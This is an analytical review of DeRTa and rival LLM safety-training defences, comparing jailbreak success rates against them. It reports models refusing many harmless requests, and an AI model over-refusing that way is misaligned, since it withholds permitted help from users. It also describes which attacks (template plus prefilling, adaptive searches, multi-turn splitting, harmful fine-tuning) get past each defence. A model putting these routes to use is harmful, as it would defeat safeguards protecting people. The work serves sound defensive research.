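All of DeRTa's safety examples are in English, and its refusals depend on one English word. To test whether the protection extends to other languages, the researchers asked a DeRTa-trained LLaMA3-70B 200 crime-related questions in each of English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. The attack success rate was between 1.0 and 3.0 per cent in every language. The paper gives no figures for the ordinarily tuned model on these questions and doesn't mention adding a jailbreak to them, so the result shows that refusal works in all five languages but not how much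 of that is due to DeRTa.

Most deployed models sample their tokens, so the researchers also varied the sampling settings for two attacks. The attack success rate changed little. On CompletingAttack, it was 4.0 per cent with greedy decoding and between 2.0 and 4.0 per cent with sampling, a difference of at most four questions. On SelfCipher, it never exceeded 0.5 per cent.

An attacker who knows how DeRTa works might try to get around the model's apology. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by prefilling each response with the same refusal, followed by an offer to answer anyway. The model still responded safely to every question.

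This is weak evidence of robustness because the researchers tried only one template and did not adjust it to the model. An adaptive attacker would try many approaches, keep what worked and perhaps search directly for inputs that make "sorry" improbable. The template's wording also describes the request as harmful, which may have prompted the model to refuse again. The researchers acknowledge that DeRTa does not remove the risk of adaptive attacks.

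The authors did not test multi-turn conversations, though they expect the method to extend to them. In a longer conversation, an attacker can spread a harmful task over several requests that each look innocent. DeRTa's training examples use openly harmful requests, so they do little to prepare the model for this. Over-refusal could also carry over from one turn to the next. *Beyond Over-Refusal* includes a multi-turn benchmark that could measure this.

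## What did independent tests and later methods find?

The most direct outside evidence on DeRTa comes from *HumorReject* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival defence that trains models to answer harmful requests with a harmless joke. The paper compared this defence with three others, including DeRTa. DeRTa stopped nearly every plain prefilling attack but did much worse against some other attacks, and both DeRTa models tested refused many harmless requests.

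### DeRTa in another team's tests

Wu and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another public collection, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge the responses. Youliang Yuan supplied the DeRTa weights. The other two defences were RecAug, which the paper calls DeepAug, and Circuit Breaker. Circuit Breaker doesn't depend on a refusal, because it trains a model so that harmful content disrupts its internal representations and it can't continue the answer coherently.

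The table gives safety rates, the percentage of responses judged safe, with Llama3-8B first and Mistral-7B second. The last row shows the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Test | Untreated | RecAug | DeRTa | Circuit Breaker | HumorReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 41 / 1 | 59 / 56 | 98 / 92 | 95 / 99 | 100 / 98 |
| Prompt template | 98 / 2 | 100 / 8 | 100 / 54 | 97 / 89 | 99 / 96 |
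| Template and prefilling | 2 / 4 | 3 / 7 | 32 / 53 | 98 / 90 | 98 / 97 |
| GCG | 88 / 4 | 99 / 66 | 97 / 61 | 99 / 89 | 98 / 95 |
| AutoDAN | 87 / 22 | 40 / 19 | 89 / 50 | 98 / 86 | 99 / 97 |
| CodeAttack | 35 / 7 | 79 / 8 | 66 / 26 | 89 / 84 | 77 / 98 |
| ReNeLLM | 44 / 9 | 63 / 19 | 86 / 30 | 84 / 85 | 92 / 95 |
| CodeChameleon | 44 / 47 | 62 / 70 | 68 / 73 | 94 / 100 | 83 / 95 |
| Harmless requests answered | 95.2 / 97.2 | 60.4 / 38.0 | 72.4 / 25.6 | 95.6 / 96.4 | 94.8 / 94.0 |

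DeRTa works as claimed against plain prefilling, the attack closest to its training. RecAug lacks RTO and did far worse, which supports the claim that RTO adds something important.

The combined attack is harder to reconcile with that claim. Against DeRTa's Llama3 model, the template (a fixed prompt that pushes the model towards compliance) never succeeded alone and prefilling alone succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, but together they succeeded in 68. The template alone leaves the model able to refuse at the first token, and prefilling alone leaves the request plainly harmful. The combination removes both advantages, and DeRTa's training data contain no examples of it. The result is consistent with the concern that DeRTa teaches a model to write "sorry" when an *openly* harmful request starts to get an answer. On Mistral, though, prefilling added nothing to the template's success. *Incomplete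 Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) likewise found that training models to refuse abruptly carried over poorly to harmful content and phrasings outside the training data.

CodeAttack matters most to the case for RTO because Yuan and colleagues found that harmful-prefix training gave no protection against it. When Wu and colleagues tested CodeAttack, RecAug was safer than DeRTa on Llama3 (79 to 66) but less safe on Mistral (8 to 26). The Llama3 gap is near the limit of what chance could produce with 100 questions, but far from the original result. Averaged across CodeAttack, ReNeLLM (which rewords the request and nests it in another task) and CodeChameleon (which encodes it in a programming problem), DeRTa still scored higher than RecAug, at 73.3 to 68.0 on Llama3 and 43.0 to 32.3 on Mistral. RTO therefore still has an advantage against disguised requests,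 but a much smaller one than in the DeRTa paper.

The starting models may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues list every defence under the instruct versions of the two models, but Yuan and colleagues trained their small models from base versions. If Yuan supplied those weights, RecAug may have benefited from Meta's safety tuning while DeRTa did not, and the "untreated" column isn't DeRTa's starting point. Size could matter too, since the DeRTa paper's CodeAttack results come from much larger models. Both teams ran GCG on the small models. Wu and colleagues' 97 per cent safety rate on Llama3 is close to the 98 per cent implied by the 2 per cent ASR that Yuan and colleagues reported, but their 61 per cent on Mistral is well below the 84 per cent implied by Yuan and colleagues' figure.

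The judging also differed. Wu and colleagues chose Claude after comparing it with GPT-4o on 200 responses from their own joking models. The two judges disagreed on nine, and five of six human evaluators sided with Claude on most of those. Wu and colleagues report no such check on DeRTa's responses, which may contain some harmful text before an apology. They told the judge to count even indirect support as unsafe, while the DeRTa paper's human judges could pass an answer with partial information. HumorReject had another advantage because its harmful training examples came from AdvBench, the source of half the test. That overlap is a reason to discount HumorReject's lead, but it doesn't explain DeRTa's low scores on Mistral.

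DeRTa failed most clearly on Mistral. The trained model refused about three-quarters of the harmless requests, yet still gave harmful answers 38 per cent of the time across the five attacks in the top rows of the table. It had become more cautious in general but not reliably better at recognising harm.

### Adding unlearning to harmful-prefix training

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOOR, which also trains on refusals that follow harmful prefixes but uses unlearning in place of DeRTa's RTO. The first part of DOOR's loss is nearly the same as DeRTa's first term. The second part compares the probability of the harmful answer under the model in training with its probability under a frozen copy. The penalty is large while the two probabilities are similar and fades once the probability under the model in training is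 much lower. Without that fade, training would keep pushing the probability down and could damage the model. A further loss on ordinary examples protects the model's general abilities.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest why Yuan and colleagues got weak results from DPO. Once the gap between the safe and harmful responses is wide enough, DPO almost stops training the model towards the safe one, even if that response is still improbable. DOOR continues to train the model towards the safe response regardless of the gap.

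A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal. The weight is the ratio of the token's probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power of one-fifth. A token that is 32 times as likely under the DPO model therefore counts double. After a harmful prefix, words such as "cannot" get extra weight. RTO is similar but cruder, since it puts all its weight on "sorry".

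On Llama-3-8B, prefilling drew harmful answers 54.7 per cent of the time before training, 7.1 per cent with RecAug, 5.5 per cent with DOOR and 3.4 per cent with W-DOOR. Most of the reduction thus came from harmful-prefix training. What DOOR and W-DOOR added mattered more against GCG, where the attack success rate was 14.3 per cent for RecAug and 9.3 per cent for both DOOR and W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues describe DeRTa but leave it out of the comparison.

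These methods helped little against multi-turn attacks. The ASR was 52.1 per cent for the untreated model and 44.7 per cent with W-DOOR. These results give little reason to share Yuan and colleagues' expectation that DeRTa would extend to such conversations. Circuit Breaker did far better, at 21.3 per cent. But it let through 33.8 per cent of prefilling attacks, compared with 5 per cent in Wu and colleagues' test of the same model family, so a defence's rank in one paper is a poor guide to its rank in another.

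### Does a refusal last once it has begun?

RTO trains only the first token of a refusal and relies on the rest to follow. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the rest often didn't follow in a 7B coding model fine-tuned on harmful examples. They were studying services that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may be harmful. They gave the model 110 harmful requests and measured the probability that it would open with a refusal. For 68 requests this probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, and 52 of the responses went on to harmful content. For another 32 it was above 0.9, and 22 of the responses went on to harmful content.

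SafeHold defends a model while a customer fine-tunes it. It keeps the model's first-token probabilities close to the original model's and also trains the model on complete refusals. Using both methods outperforms using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

Harmful fine-tuning had damaged these models, so the result doesn't show that a DeRTa model would abandon its own refusals. In the DeRTa paper's test with a prefilled apology and an offer to answer anyway, the model stayed safe. But the result from the damaged models still supports keeping DeRTa's first term, which trains on whole refusals, and it fits the paper's ablation, where RTO did better with that term than without it.

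### Do stock refusals cause over-refusal?

In Wu and colleagues' test, RecAug also made both models refuse far more harmless requests, so harmful-prefix training can cause over-refusal without RTO. In Zhao and colleagues' test, however, RecAug did not increase over-refusal. They measured an XSTest refusal rate of 40.9 per cent for the untreated Llama-3-8B and 39.6 per cent with RecAug. The untreated model refused under 5 per cent in Wu and colleagues' test, so the two teams must have scored the benchmark differently. Over-refusal evidently depends on the training recipe, including how long training lasts, since Zhao and colleagues saw it fall as training went on.

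The wording of the refusals also matters. Kim and Kim trained models on the stock refusal sentence, the explanation, or both. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 48 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests with the stock sentence alone, 71 per cent with explanations alone and 39 per cent with both. Dropping the stock sentence had little effect on safety, as average compliance across four jailbreak-style benchmarks was 20 per cent with explanations alone and 21 per cent with both. Explanations that named the specific harm raised the share of harmless requests answered to 80 per cent, with compliance on plainly harmful requests at 4 to 5 per cent.

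Kim and Kim argue that training a model to refuse every harmful request with the same stock sentence teaches it to react to surface features such as alarming words. If they are right, RTO's single stock token, "sorry", is an extreme case and a plausible cause of DeRTa's over-refusal, though Kim and Kim tested neither RTO nor prefilling. Replacing "sorry" with an explanation would be hard, because RTO's target has to work at any point in any answer.

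HumorReject avoids the problem by training the model to respond to harmful requests with jokes instead of refusals. A joke can follow "Sure, here is" without contradicting what the model has already written. To test whether this explained the method's success, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with plain refusals in place of the jokes. Under the combined template and prefilling attack, on a different set of harmful requests, the safety rate was about 3 per cent with refusals and 95 per cent with jokes. The refusals in this experiment always began at the first token, so the results don't show that jokes work better than refusals trained to begin partway through a response.

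In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found another way to move most of the training away from refusals. They trained models largely on how an honest, considerate character would answer personality questions and everyday dilemmas, with a small share of refused jailbreaks. They then tested the models by prefilling each response with one compliant sentence. The base Llama3.1-8B gave harmful answers 42.6 per cent of the time after conventional safety tuning and 16.5 per cent after the character training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already had safety tuning, did better with further conventional tuning (17.2 per cent) than with the character training (28.6 per cent). The newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave harmful answers only 2.0 per cent of the time before any further training. This is encouraging, but a single sentence with no harmful content is a mild form of prefilling.

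### Checking for harm while the model writes

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used much longer prefixes and did not change the model's weights. Their method relies on the header, a short run of marker tokens before each of the model's turns in a chat. Since refusals in safety data come straight after the header, they reasoned that the model's ability to recognize harm should be strongest there. At regular intervals, the software copies the text so far and adds a new header to the copy. In one version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the header, and the software stops the original response if they contain a refusal. In the other, a probe (a simple linear classifier) uses the model's internal activations at the header to classify the text as harmful or harmless.

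The researchers prefilled 500 tokens of harmful answers to AdvBench requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4 per cent of the time untreated, 58.1 per cent with RecAug (Qi and colleagues' method), 90.8 per cent with the first version of the check and 100 per cent with the probe. They did not test DeRTa in this test. It might hold up better than RecAug because it trains on refusals much deeper into an answer than the 100 tokens that Qi and colleagues used.

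The probe results also support Yuan and colleagues' view that a model which must decide whether to refuse before writing anything decides too early. At the start of a response, the activations for harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart. They separated clearly as the response grew, but only at the inserted header, not at the last ordinary token. Tian and colleagues found a similar gap between the information available to a model and its behaviour. After harmful fine-tuning, a linear classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the models complied with about 97 to 98 per cent of the harmful ones.

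Further training can also weaken protection stored in the weights. After 50 steps of tuning on harmless instructions, RecAug's refusals after 100 prefilled tokens fell from 90 to 10 per cent, while the probe stayed above 99 per cent after 1,000 steps. DeRTa may be vulnerable to the same effect. On XSTest, the probe flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless requests, but users would also face the unchanged model's own refusals, at 14.0 per cent.

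The check works only where the operator controls the software. Anyone running an open-weight model can switch the check off, whereas a defence in the weights, such as DeRTa, takes some effort to remove.

### Judging a draft before replying

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so they can attempt a harmful answer there without showing it to the user. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model summarises the answer it would give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then replies or refuses. The rationale is close to DeRTa's, that answering a disguised request reveals that it is harmful. But the model can finish its draft before judging it, so it doesn't have to stop mid-sentence to refuse.

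Fine-tuning raised the average safety rate of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct across seven attack conditions and the plain requests from 50.1 to 90.5 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 99.3 per cent. Against PAIR, the attack that DeRTa handled worst on its base models, the rate rose from 26.2 per cent to 69.7 per cent with fine-tuning and 96.8 per cent with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used the same judge as the test, but two other judges gave similarly high scores.

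The model also refused fewer harmless requests, answering 97.2 per cent of those in XSTest after fine-tuning, up from 93.6 per cent before training. More than half of the 80,000 training examples were harmless, and many of these were written to look like jailbreaks. DeRTa's data lack such examples. But average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 61.9 to 59.8 per cent, and to 57.6 per cent with reinforcement learning.

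A chain of thought doesn't guarantee that the model will deliberate. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and several replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the reasoning influences refusal. They then picked prompts where the chain settled the outcome and regenerated the rest of the output from successive sentences in the chain.

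In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. For one request, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the opening described someone else asking the question, but almost always complied when the opening treated it as the model's own problem to work out. This resembles shallow alignment, but at the start of the reasoning instead of the start of the reply. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually. The prompts were selected for their unstable outcomes, so these results don't show how often a single sentence determines the outcome in ordinary use.
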